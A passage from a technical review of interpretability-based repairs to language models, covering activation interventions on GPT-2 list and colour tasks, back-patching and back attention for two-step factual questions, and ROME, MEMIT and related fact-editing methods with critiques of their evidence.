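The result is more useful as evidence about the mechanism. It indicates that GPT-2 can represent a position in this subspace and retrieve the object there, at least in short lists, but often fails to produce the right position signal by itself. The intervention supplied that signal without teaching the model to work out which object was missing.

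A user could apply the same setting to every prompt without knowing the answer. A setting that always pointed to the second of three objects would be right about a third of the time, if the missing object is equally likely to be in each position. A weaker fixed signal might do better by offsetting the bias towards the last item. The sweep already included the runs needed to check this, since it applied each of the 9,261 settings to every prompt regardless of the answer. The best single setting's accuracy on new prompts would be a fair estimate of what a user could gain. The published maps show where the mover head attended, which is not enough to tell whether a fixed setting would improve accuracy.

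In their abstract, which NeurIPS also published, Merullo and colleagues say that they improved performance on the Laundry List task both by manipulating internal representations and by editing weights. The paper's results support only the claim about representations, because the researchers measured their weight edits to GPT-2 and Pythia-160m only on the indirect object task.

A weight edit would be the same for every prompt, so to improve list recall it would have to make the model itself better at computing the signal, for example by changing what the inhibition heads read from the repeated objects. The 86% figure is not evidence for or against the existence of such an edit.

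### Choosing and scoring settings on the same prompts

Merullo and colleagues used the entire dataset for each N to map the regions, and they mention no separate test prompts, so they appear to have chosen and scored the settings on the same examples.

How much this could inflate the result depends on the number of objects. With 250 prompts and three positions, there are about 83 prompts for each position. Suppose ten settings each have a true accuracy of 86%, and a researcher keeps whichever scores best on those 83 prompts. On average, its score will be up to 6 points too high. With eight positions, there are only about 31 prompts for each, and the same procedure could inflate a true accuracy of 51% by up to 14 points.

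The actual inflation is probably less than 6 points, because the maps sort settings by the mover head's attention rather than by accuracy, and neighbouring settings are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Even if it were the full 6 points, most of the gain with three objects would remain, but the figure for eight objects is less certain.

New prompts built from the same 22 objects would be a weak test for long lists, because any two prompts with 20 objects share at least 18 of them. Testing lists of animals or cities in other sentence patterns would show whether the map applies to lists in general or only to this shopping template.

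### A control with the same knowledge

Another way to test the explanation is to intervene in a random subspace, using the same knowledge of the answer. A researcher would pick three random directions, sweep the same range of strengths, find the setting that best directed the mover head's attention to each position, and use that setting whenever the missing object was in that position. If accuracy with three objects also rose to about 86%, the gain would come from knowing the answer and searching thousands of settings, rather than from anything special about the inhibition channel. If accuracy barely changed, the evidence for the channel's role would be much stronger.

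A random direction could have some effect, because almost any direction matches some tokens better than others. But to work across the whole dataset, it would have to favour the same position whichever word was there. Replacing the outputs of random heads had no such effect in the name task, so a random direction is less likely to have a large effect on lists. However, Merullo and colleagues report no equivalent control for the list task.

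Random directions are also a weak control, because mover head 9.9 may hardly read them. A stronger control would use components that the head reads strongly. Component 8.3.0 would be a candidate, since it has a high composition score with 9.9 but does not carry the signal for choosing between names. If a space built from such components gave a much smaller gain, the gain from the inhibition components would have to come from something more specific than the mover head reading them strongly.

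### Is the space too crowded?

Merullo and colleagues use the map to explain both of GPT-2's weaknesses on the task. Even in long lists, signals for the first and last objects have their own regions, which fits the model's preference for later items. Signals for the middle objects share the rest of the space. Longer lists divide the space into smaller areas until the model can no longer select the right one. The researchers believe GPT-2 has learned to represent these positions but cannot move through the space well enough by itself.

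Crowding cannot be the main cause of the errors on short lists. With three objects the regions are wide, and supplying a suitable signal removed a net 22 of the 36 errors per 100 prompts, so those errors must have come from a poor signal. Crowding has more support as an explanation for longer lists, since even a signal chosen using the correct answer gave only about 51% accuracy with eight objects. But the search was coarse, and the researchers note that its range may not have been the best one. A finer search might find better settings for the middle objects.

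The model's own signal might also weaken as the list gets longer for a reason unrelated to crowding. A head that attends to several repeated objects writes an average of what it copies from them. Suppose a head represents three list positions as −1, 0 and 1 and attends equally to the two repeated objects. It writes 0.5 if the first object is missing and −0.5 if the last is missing. With N positions spread evenly around zero, the output for a missing object at position p is −p/(N − 1), which is half the size of p in a list of three and one-seventh the size in a list of eight. Real heads do not attend equally to every object and several of them work together, so this is only a hypothesis.

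One could test both explanations by recording what the inhibition heads write in ordinary runs and plotting it on the map. If the model's wrong answers came from signals in the wrong region, the heads would be computing the position badly. If the answers were wrong even with signals in the right region, the problem would be in retrieval. The three chosen directions might also miss part of what the model normally uses. The methods in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) could help check this, because they identify the low-dimensional features that cause a head to attend to a token.

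### How newer models find an item in a list

Research on more recent models suggests that they often represent positions in the middle of a list imprecisely. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied prompts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" Earlier work on two or three such pairs had found that models locate the pair containing "pie" by its position and then retrieve the name there. *Mixing Mechanisms* used lists of up to 20 groups and tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion weights.

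They ran each model on an altered prompt, saved the residual stream at the last token just before the model retrieved its answer, and inserted it into a run on the original prompt. They designed the prompts so that different kinds of signal would produce different answers. In one example, the original list is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. In the altered prompt the question is what Ann loves, and the answer is "pie", in the second pair. The possible outcomes on the original list are as follows:

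| What the inserted vector conveys | Answer |
|---|---|
| Position: "the second pair" | jam |
| The word in the question: "Ann" | ale |
| A direct pointer to the word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | tea |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the signals in the top three rows positional, lexical and reflexive. With 20 groups, the positional signal determined Gemma-2 2B's answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others were items close to the indicated position. The signal for the tenth group thus indicated only an approximate position. In the two models the researchers tested at every length from 3 to 20 groups, the positional signal became less effective for middle groups as the list grew.

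They summarised the results in a formula for the score of item i:

```
score(i)  =  w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²)  +  w_lex · [i = i_L]  +  w_ref · [i = i_R]
```

N is a bell curve centred on the position i_P, and its width σ varies along the list. Each term in square brackets is 1 for the one item that its signal, lexical or reflexive, selects and 0 for all others. The w's are weights fitted to the data, and the lexical and reflexive weights vary with the item's position. The formula's predictions matched Gemma's probabilities with a score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. A rule that used only an exact position scored 0.44, lower than giving every item the same probability (0.50). Keeping all three signals but replacing the bell curve with an exact position reduced agreement to 0.85, so the bell curve's spread is an important part of the formula.

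These findings support a version of the capacity explanation. The sharp ends, the vague middle and the decline with length all appear in models far larger than GPT-2. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict an item's position from the models' internal vectors. The first and last groups were easy to tell apart, but the middle ones overlapped, and the overlap grew with list length. This overlap appeared in the vectors at both the listed items and the last token.

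In the score formula for GPT-2's mover head, items whose vectors overlap have similar values of k_j, so an intervention at the last token cannot separate them, however precisely it sets the signal. This might be why the chosen settings helped much less with eight objects than with three, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not study GPT-2.

Newer models can answer correctly despite a vague position signal because they combine it with the sharper lexical and reflexive signals. Gemma consistently gave the right answer when the position signal agreed with one of the others. Those other signals are less helpful in the Laundry List task. The prompt contains no partner word to look up, since "cup" differs from the other objects only in not having been repeated. A direct pointer to "cup" could still work, but an earlier part of the model would first have to identify it as the missing item. Gur-Arieh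 and colleagues tested only items that appear together in a group, so how large models find a missing item remains unknown. The 6.9-billion-weight Pythia's strong results could come from a more precise position signal or from another kind of pointer. In the Qwen family, the position signal did become more effective as the models grew.

The other two signals would also affect the result of editing the position signal in one of these models, particularly in the middle of a list. The relative strength of the three signals changes with the text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups, the lexical signal weakened. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the position signal almost vanished for the first half of the list, apart from the first group, but remained stronger in the second half. A setting that selects the third item in a short list might therefore select nothing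 useful when the same items are scattered through a long document.

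## Two more repairs: coloured objects and two-step factual questions

In 2023, the year before their study of lists, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick made a larger repair to GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer version of GPT-2. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, they asked whether the heads that solve the indirect object task also work on questions about colours. They found a step that was going wrong, and correcting it raised accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7%. In 2024 another group traced failures on two-step factual questions to a timing problem inside the model, and found corrections for up to 66% of them. Both repairs required knowing the right answer, but later researchers used the second diagnosis to build methods that don't.

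### The Coloured Objects task

Each prompt describes three objects and asks for the colour of one of them, for example:

```
On the table, there is a green mug, a red leash, and a black bowl.
What color is the leash?
```

Each prompt begins with a solved example of the same kind, which shows the model that it should reply with a colour. Merullo and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts from 17 objects and 8 colours. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours in the question, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On the indirect object task, the same model preferred the right name on every prompt.

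Path patching showed that the model handles the two tasks in much the same way. Early heads detect a repeated word ("leash" in this example), and mover heads copy one of the candidates to the output. Between these steps, the colour task uses heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 instead of the inhibition heads. These three heads attend to the question and pass on which object it is about. Merullo and colleagues call them content gatherer heads. When they blocked these heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to guessing. Blocking the attention of randomly chosen heads in the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

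To estimate the overlap, the researchers took the most important 2% of heads at each stage of either task. The two tasks shared 25 of the resulting 32 heads, or 78%. The other seven were three content gatherers, three inhibition heads and one head that lowers the score of the word it attends to. The percentage depends on the cutoff, and the researchers say they have no exact way to measure overlap. The colour circuit overlapped much less with the circuit for a task about dates, in which the model has to complete a range such as "1732 to 17" with a later year. Only 4 of the 18 components in the date circuit also belonged to the colour circuit.

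### Redirecting four heads

The inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 were active in the colour task but did not help. At the last token they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example, so they suppressed right and wrong colours alike. Replacing their output with output from another prompt improved the model's preference for the right answer by 1–3%. The heads lacked their usual cue, repetition, because the question does not repeat the wrong colours.

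The seventh head, 19.1, is a negative mover head. In the indirect object task, it attends to the repeated name and directly lowers that name's score. In the colour task, it attended mostly to the first token of the prompt, which is common for heads with no useful effect.

Merullo and colleagues overwrote the attention of these four heads at the last token. For the prompt about the leash, each head would receive these settings:

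```
A(last token, "green")  =  0.5
A(last token, "black")  =  0.5
```

The heads' own OV matrices then determined what they copied from the two wrong colours. This was an activation intervention. The paper's abstract places all four heads in the middle layers, although head 19.1 is near the end of the model.

| Heads redirected | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head only | 78.1% |
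| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention caused no new mistakes. But whoever sets the heads has to know which two of the three colours are wrong, so the gain depends on knowing the answer in advance, as it did with lists.

The result for the negative mover head alone is weak evidence of how GPT-2 chooses a colour, because the model always picks one of three colours and this head directly lowers the scores of two of them. The inhibition heads provide better evidence because they act mainly through the mover heads. On the 496 prompts that the model had already answered correctly, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%, and their contribution to the right answer's score roughly tripled. The account of the indirect object task correctly predicts these changes, even though the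 colour prompts have different words and a different structure.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 cannot use its inhibition heads properly here because information arrives too late. To suppress only the wrong colours, these heads need information about which object the question is about. The content gatherers that supply it are in layers 11 to 13, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. They did not test this idea, but they proposed that a model able to run its layers a second time might avoid the problem. A second run would not fix every error. Head 19.15, for example, copies the word "brown" too readily, even from the solved example.

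### Where a model resolves each step of a factual question

Information that arrives too late may also explain why larger models fail to combine facts. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To complete this prompt, a model has to identify the performer, John Lennon, and then recall his wife, Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

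The researchers built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion weights. They removed questions that a model could answer by a shortcut. For instance, a model that also completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" may be linking her to the song without using Lennon. Of the questions a model got wrong, they kept only those where it answered each step correctly when asked separately, so missing knowledge could not explain the errors.

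The study used a method called Patchscopes to find where the model works out each step. Patchscopes takes a vector from the model's run on the question and inserts it into a different prompt, in place of a word that the model is about to describe. If the model then describes John Lennon, the vector contained enough information to identify him. The method misses some cases, since at the last token it found the answer for only 71–86% of the questions that the models had answered correctly.

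These are the layers at which each entity first appeared, on average, in the 32-layer Llama 3 8B:

| Entity found | Token | Correct answers | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge (Lennon) | "Imagine" | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Bridge (Lennon) | Last token | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| Answer (Ono) | Last token | 13.5 | 17.2 |

The model usually identifies Lennon at the word "Imagine" in its early layers. Its middle layers carry information from there to the last token, where the answer appears. Biran and colleagues infer that if the first step finishes too late, the remaining layers may not hold the fact needed for the second step.

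The evidence for this delay is uneven. The bridge entity appeared later in failures than in correct answers in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B. The order at the last token is also unclear. In the correct answers above, Yoko Ono appears there slightly before John Lennon on average. But each average covers only the questions in which Patchscopes found that entity, so the steps may still happen in the expected order in a given question.

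### Back-patching and the 66% figure

If the problem is that the first step finishes too late, giving its result back to the earlier layers should help. Back-patching does this by running the model twice on the same prompt:

```
first run:     save the vector at one token in a later layer
second run:    put it at the same token in an earlier layer, then continue
```

Copying a vector from layer 20 to layer 8, for example, lets the layers after 8 process it again. The vector comes from the model's own run on the question, so nobody has to supply the name "John Lennon", as earlier repairs of this kind required.

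Biran and colleagues tried this at two tokens, the end of the first step ("Imagine") and the end of the prompt:

| Model | Failed questions | Corrected at "Imagine" | Corrected at last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 351 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 413 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 371 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 595 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 63% | 62% |

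A question counted as corrected if back-patching between any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has up to 496 pairs in which the vector moves to an earlier layer, and an 80-layer model has up to 3,160. Only someone who already knows the answer can tell which pair worked. So although a successful patch existed for 66% of Pythia 6.9B's failures, this does not mean back-patching would raise the model's accuracy by that much.

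The researchers also report a 100% rate on questions the models had already answered correctly. This means only that at least one patch kept the answer right for each question, so a patch with fixed layers could still break some answers.

Trying hundreds of patches can make a weak effect look strong. If each of 496 patches had an independent 0.2% chance of producing the right answer, at least one would succeed on 63% of questions. Real patches are not independent, and the successful ones followed a pattern that luck alone would not produce. Successful patches at the last token mostly moved a vector from an upper layer to a low one. Patches at "Imagine" never succeeded when they placed the vector in one of the highest layers, where little processing remained.

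This pattern fits the idea that the model needs more layers to finish, but *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) proposes instead that the later vector makes up for weak recall in the early layers, and so makes the model more likely to give the answer. On this account, the model doesn't have to complete one step before starting the next. Both explanations predict that back-patching will help, so its success isn't evidence for one over the other.

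Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching is not a practical way to run a model. They expect chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its intermediate steps, to be far more effective.

### Choosing the patch without the answer

In *Auto-Patching*, Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025) tested a version that a user could run. They fixed the layers in advance, copying from layer 15 to layer 8 in Llama 2 7B, and trained a classifier to decide which tokens to patch. The classifier needed the right answers only during training. On 1,024 two-step questions, accuracy rose from 18.45% to 23.63%, while chain-of-thought prompting reached 27.44%.

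The net gain equals about 6% of the questions the model had failed. In the earlier study, choosing the best pair of layers for each question corrected 41–42% of the same model's failures. The figures are not directly comparable, because Jan and colleagues did not limit their test to questions where the model knew both facts. But the difference suggests that much of the earlier success depended on using the answer to choose the layers.

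Jan and colleagues trained the classifier on data from 1,024 prompts and do not describe a separate set for the final test, so the gain may not have been measured on held-out data. But the classifier had little room to memorise answers, because it patched almost every token except the first one or a full stop. Running layers 9 to 15 twice would do nearly the same thing without a classifier.

### Training a connection back to the early layers

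Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, use training to determine what to send back. They began with prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", which should continue with "Leopold". On 568 questions of this form about people, Llama 2 7B gave the right person 52.3% of the time and the bridge entity (in this example, Mozart's mother Maria) 42.4% of the time.

In the failures, the last token drew more heavily on the upper layers at the word "mother". Those layers already favour "Maria", because it would be the right continuation if the prompt ended there. When this information reaches the last token around layer 28, it activates some of the knowledge that links Maria to Leopold, but it raises Maria's score more than Leopold's. Yu and colleagues therefore agree only partly with Biran and colleagues. Yu's group argues that the second step does take place, but too weakly to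 outweigh the intermediate answer.

Their remedy adds an attention operation that lets an early layer read from later ones:

```
B  =  softmax( (h_low · W_Q)(h_high · W_K)ᵀ / √d ) · h_high · W_V · W_O
```

Here h_low is the input to the early layer, h_high holds the vectors from higher layers at every token, and d is the number of dimensions used to compare them. The model runs once to compute these vectors, adds B to the early layer's input, and runs again. Gradient descent trains the four W matrices while the original weights stay fixed. For Llama 3 8B, Yu and colleagues put the added weights at 0.002% of the model's total, or about 160,000.

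They added the operation at layer 6 of five models and tested it on 3,484 questions from the dataset of Biran and colleagues:

| Model | Before | With back attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.5% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.5% | 37.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.8% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.9% | 34.6% |

These gains do not depend on knowing the answer when the model runs, but it is unclear how much of them comes from better recall. Yu and colleagues compared the trained models only with untrained ones, and they do not say how they split these questions between training and testing. Training could also have taught the models the form of answer the test expects. The largest model had the lowest score before training, which would be surprising if the test measured recall alone. Comparing the trained models with a LoRA of similar size, trained on the same questions,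 would show how much the connection itself contributes.

Yu and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment, training small transformers from scratch to add two or three numbers. A one-layer model reached 83.8% accuracy, a two-layer model 92.5%, and a one-layer model with back attention 93.8%. Back attention, which lets a layer use its own later output, can thus substitute for a second layer, at least in simple arithmetic.

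### Written reasoning and newer models

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, inserted a vector for the correct bridge entity into two-step questions, one layer at a time. This raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26% in early-to-middle layers but failed in late layers. The insertion helped at layers 2 to 10 in Qwen2.5-7B and 6 to 12 in Qwen3-8B. This is more direct evidence than back-patching that the second step needs the bridge entity early enough, because Shi knew what the inserted vector represented.

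It is no more usable as a repair, since it requires the intermediate answer. Someone who has that answer can type it into the question, which gave 22–34%.

Chain-of-thought achieves the same thing without anyone supplying the name. Once a model has written "John Lennon", the name is part of its input, and every layer can process it. In practice, written reasoning has replaced back-patching on two-step questions. Yu and colleagues argue that back attention could still use less computation overall. They estimate that it takes 1.8 times as much computation per token but saves the model from writing many intermediate tokens. Using it in place of written reasoning would make oversight harder, because people can read written steps far more easily than vectors passed between layers.

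Models still combine facts unreliably when they don't write out the steps. Shi found that three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights answered only about half of another set of questions correctly. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also describes a persistent gap between recalling facts and combining them, even when a model has retrieved the bridge entity.

*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) examines why written reasoning becomes less accurate when a problem needs more steps than usual, as when a model that can multiply two-digit numbers has to multiply a three-digit number by an eight-digit one. It proposes Test-time Correction of Reasoning, a light intervention that corrects such errors while the model runs and is again an activation-level approach in spirit.

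## Rewriting single facts in the weights

The repairs to lists, colours and two-step questions either changed a model's signals while it ran or gave it an extra connection. Changing the stored weights once is more convenient for correcting a single outdated fact, such as who leads a country. The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They looked for the place where a model recalls a fact, then rewrote a matrix there.

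### Tracing one fact

GPT-2 XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". To find out which internal vectors matter for this answer, Meng and colleagues compared three kinds of run:

```
clean run:       normal prompt; save every internal vector
corrupted run:   add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle"
restored run:    add the same noise, but put back one saved vector
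```

The noise hides the subject, so the model usually loses the answer. If putting back a single vector brings "Seattle" back, that vector must carry information about the fact. The measure is the rise in the answer's probability:

```
indirect effect  =  P(Seattle | noise, vector restored)  −  P(Seattle | noise)
```

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which later tested the method, gives an example in which noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a vector raised the probability to 0.5, that vector's indirect effect would be 0.499.

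Meng and colleagues call this procedure causal tracing. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the correct answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The MLP traces restored about ten neighbouring layers at a time, so the results identify a range of layers rather than a single one.

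From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers read the subject's name and add what the model has memorised about the subject to the residual stream. In their account, attention heads in later layers then copy this information to the last token of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

### Writing a new fact

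ROME treats the MLP's output matrix W as a store of keys and values. The key k is W's input, a vector of activations, and the value is the MLP's output, Wk. To change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome in the model, an editor needs the key for "Eiffel Tower" and a value that leads the model to output "Rome".

To get the key, written k\*, the researchers put the name after 50 short random openings and average the MLP's activations at its last token. To get the value, v\*, they use gradient descent to search for a vector that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the MLP's output. The loss also penalises changes in how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower. This search leaves the weights alone. A single formula then writes the pair into the matrix:

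```
W'  =  W + Λ · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Λ   =  (v* − W·k*) / ( (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ · k* )
```

The vector Λ is the difference between the new value and the current one, scaled so that W'k\* equals v\* exactly. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, measures how strongly ordinary keys use each direction. Multiplying k\* by the inverse of C shifts the edit towards directions that ordinary text seldom uses.

Suppose each key has two numbers, C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and k\* is (1, 1). Then C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1), and its product with k\* is 1.25. The key (1, 1) receives the whole change, while the common key (1, 0) receives 0.25/1.25, or 20% of it. Without C, the common key would receive 50%. The formula limits the disturbance to other memories but does not remove it.

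ROME is only partly an edit from a mechanism. Tracing suggested which matrix to change, but gradient descent found what to write there.

Meng and colleagues tested it on CounterFact, their set of 21,919 false statements that models initially consider unlikely. They checked whether the false answer became more probable than the true one, both for the edited prompt and for rephrasings. They also checked neighbouring subjects, for which the original answer is true and should stay ahead:

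| Model and method | Edited prompt | Rephrased | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, limited fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

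GPT-J is an open model with 6 billion weights. Ordinary fine-tuning taught both models the new statement but damaged many neighbouring facts. Limiting how far each weight could move damaged fewer of them, but the edit often failed when the statement was reworded. ROME did well at teaching the statement, making it hold when reworded and preserving neighbouring facts, although 15 volunteers found text produced after a ROME edit somewhat less fluent than text produced after the limited fine-tuning.

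The neighbour test is lenient because it only checks whether the true answer is more probable than the false one. If the probability of a true answer fell from 90% to 30%, the fact would still count as preserved as long as the false answer stayed below 30%.

### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

After the Eiffel Tower edit, GPT-J also used the new location when answering related questions. Meng and colleagues report that it gave directions from Berlin as if the tower were in Rome, and suggested places in Rome when they asked about nearby sights.

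The forum post *But is it really in Rome* describes further tests, mostly on GPT-2, in which the edit had much less reach:

| Prompt | Continuation after the edit |
|---|---|
| How can I get to the Eiffel Tower? | "You can get to the tower by driving past the colosseum" |
| The famous tower in Rome is called the | "Colosseum" |
| The famous tower in Paris is called the | "Eiffel Tower" |

This pattern arises because the edit acts strongly only when the MLP produces a key close to k\*, which requires the name "Eiffel Tower" in the text. The phrase "the famous tower in Rome" produces a different key, so the model behaves as before. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a fact and its reverse need separate edits.

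Describing a subject instead of naming it can bypass an edit for the same reason. After an edit to make the model give Jeff Bezos's mother tongue as French, it also wrote that he was born in Paris and had a French wife. But it gave the mother tongue of "the founder of Amazon" as Spanish. An edit to the origin of "cheese" had no visible effect on "fromage", yet similar edits sometimes changed the answer for cheddar or feta. How far an edit spreads seems to depend on which names have similar keys, and these may not be the names the fact logically applies to.

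An edit can also affect unrelated sentences. In one experiment, researchers edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome. When given "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", the edited model continued with "Rome". The edit probably makes "Rome" more likely whenever the edited name appears nearby, whatever the sentence is about.

Even a perfect editing method would need more instructions than "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome". Someone would also have to decide what stands in its place in Paris and whether the people who built it worked in Italy.

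### Does tracing show where to edit?

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing there should work better than editing elsewhere. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already answered correctly. They traced each fact separately, then used ROME to replace it with a false one, trying the edit at each of nine layers. They scored each edit by the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. For example, an increase from 0.02 to 0.51 would score 0.5.

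The tracing results hardly predicted these scores. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, yet edits within that range changed them successfully.

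However, there was little variation to explain, since ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the layer's apparent importance may therefore come from the poor results at the last layer, and a correlation is hard to detect when nearly every edit succeeds.

Other experiments by Hase and colleagues remove much of this concern. They got similar results with rephrased prompts, neighbouring subjects, GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and another way of locating facts. They also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these methods and goals, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more room for tracing to help, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

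The link was clearest when the model was fine-tuned to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, a task that closely copies the conditions of tracing. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance.

These results are strong evidence against using a fact's trace to choose which layer to edit. They also show that a successful edit at one layer does not prove that the model stored the fact there. To support that claim, a researcher would need to show that similar edits elsewhere fail.

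These results don't refute the other findings from tracing. Meng and colleagues tried edits at many combinations of layer and token, and found that the last token of the subject's name worked best. Edits to GPT-2 XL generalised best at layer 18, fairly close to the tracing peak at layer 15. Meng and colleagues' results are averages over many facts, and tracing can identify a generally good region without predicting which layer in it is best for a given fact. We would also expect this if any middle MLP can store any fact.

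Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several other layers have added, since all layers write to the same residual stream. An edit might also work through a normally dormant pathway. They tested short English prompts on models of up to 6 billion weights, so their results don't show whether better location methods would help with other behaviours or larger models.

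### Consequences the model fails to draw

If an edit changes Fernando Santos's citizenship, the model's answer to "Who is the head of state of Fernando Santos's country?" should change too. *MQuAKE* (2023) tests such consequences with questions that combine an edited fact with others. With every editing method tested except fine-tuning, GPT-J recalled real-world updates almost perfectly. But the edited models answered the combined questions much less accurately than the unedited model did, and their accuracy fell further when more edits were made at once. Accuracy improved substantially when the edited models wrote out their reasoning steps.

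In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), GPT-2 XL recalled the new fact in 61.5% of cases after a ROME edit, but correctly answered only 12.5% of the questions that required two to four steps of reasoning. The figures for GPT-J were 52.5% and 23.2%.

Unedited models also struggle to combine facts, but ROME adds another difficulty. Suppose an editor changes Portugal's head of state and then asks for the head of state of Santos's country. The question doesn't name Portugal, so the model has to infer it internally, and the key that ROME edited may never appear. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that also edits deeper layers, because those layers handle subjects that the question doesn't name.

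Their own method, MCircKE, starts by looking for the circuit that answers the multi-step question. They take a prompt about Santos and a matching one about Lionel Messi, whose country has a different head of state. For each connection e between parts of the model, they estimate how much the answer depends on the difference between the two prompts:

```
importance(e)  ≈  (signal for Santos − signal for Messi) × average gradient
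```

This gradient is taken with respect to the signal, not a weight. Averaging it over five steps between the two prompts reduces the chance of missing a connection whose local gradient is near zero. The method keeps the 4,000 to 10,000 most important connections, depending on the model, and trains a LoRA only on the matrices that belong to those connections.

The table gives accuracy on multi-step questions. CaKE is a rival method that trains the model on invented multi-step examples of the new fact:

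| Method | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 15.0% | 12.5% | 23.2% |
| LoRA | 24.1% | 25.6% | 9.8% |
| CaKE | 35.0% | 40.5% | 56.3% |
| MCircKE | 50.4% | 49.0% | 59.3% |

MCircKE's advantage over CaKE shrank from 15 points on the smallest model to 3 on the largest. MCircKE changed scores on two general tests by 0.24 points or less.

Accuracy depended heavily on which part of the model was trained. On 1,000 cases with GPT-2 Large, training along the circuit gave 67.7% accuracy on multi-step questions, compared with 39.3% for training the whole model, 26.0% for training all the MLPs, and 15.1% for training an equal number of random connections. But random connections are a weak control. A stronger test would edit one fact by training along the circuit found for another, since circuits for different questions overlapped much more than random sets did. If that worked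 as well, editors would not need to search for a new circuit for each edit.

The gains also depend on knowing the question in advance. Zhao and colleagues find each circuit with a prompt that chains together the original facts behind the test question. The prompt therefore gives the method the chain of reasoning the test will use, though not the new answer. A real edit can have many consequences that its author didn't anticipate, and the reported accuracy may not extend to them. The researchers also made only one edit at a time.

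### Damage from repeated edits

Each rank-one edit slightly changes the output for other keys, and these changes can add up. *But is it really in Rome* estimates that ROME can make about 10 edits before performance suffers. MEMIT, a successor from the same research group, spreads its changes over several layers and can write thousands of facts at once.

MEMIT is much less reliable when it writes facts one at a time. In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) made 1,000 successive single edits to Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Qwen2.5 7B. With MEMIT, all three models ended up scoring zero on both recalling the new facts and preserving neighbouring ones. Writing the same number of facts in ten batches of 100 avoided a complete collapse.

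AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to protect existing knowledge with a geometric constraint. It adds this matrix to W:

```
Δ  =  R·Kᵀ·P · ( K_p·K_pᵀ·P  +  K·Kᵀ·P  +  I )⁻¹
```

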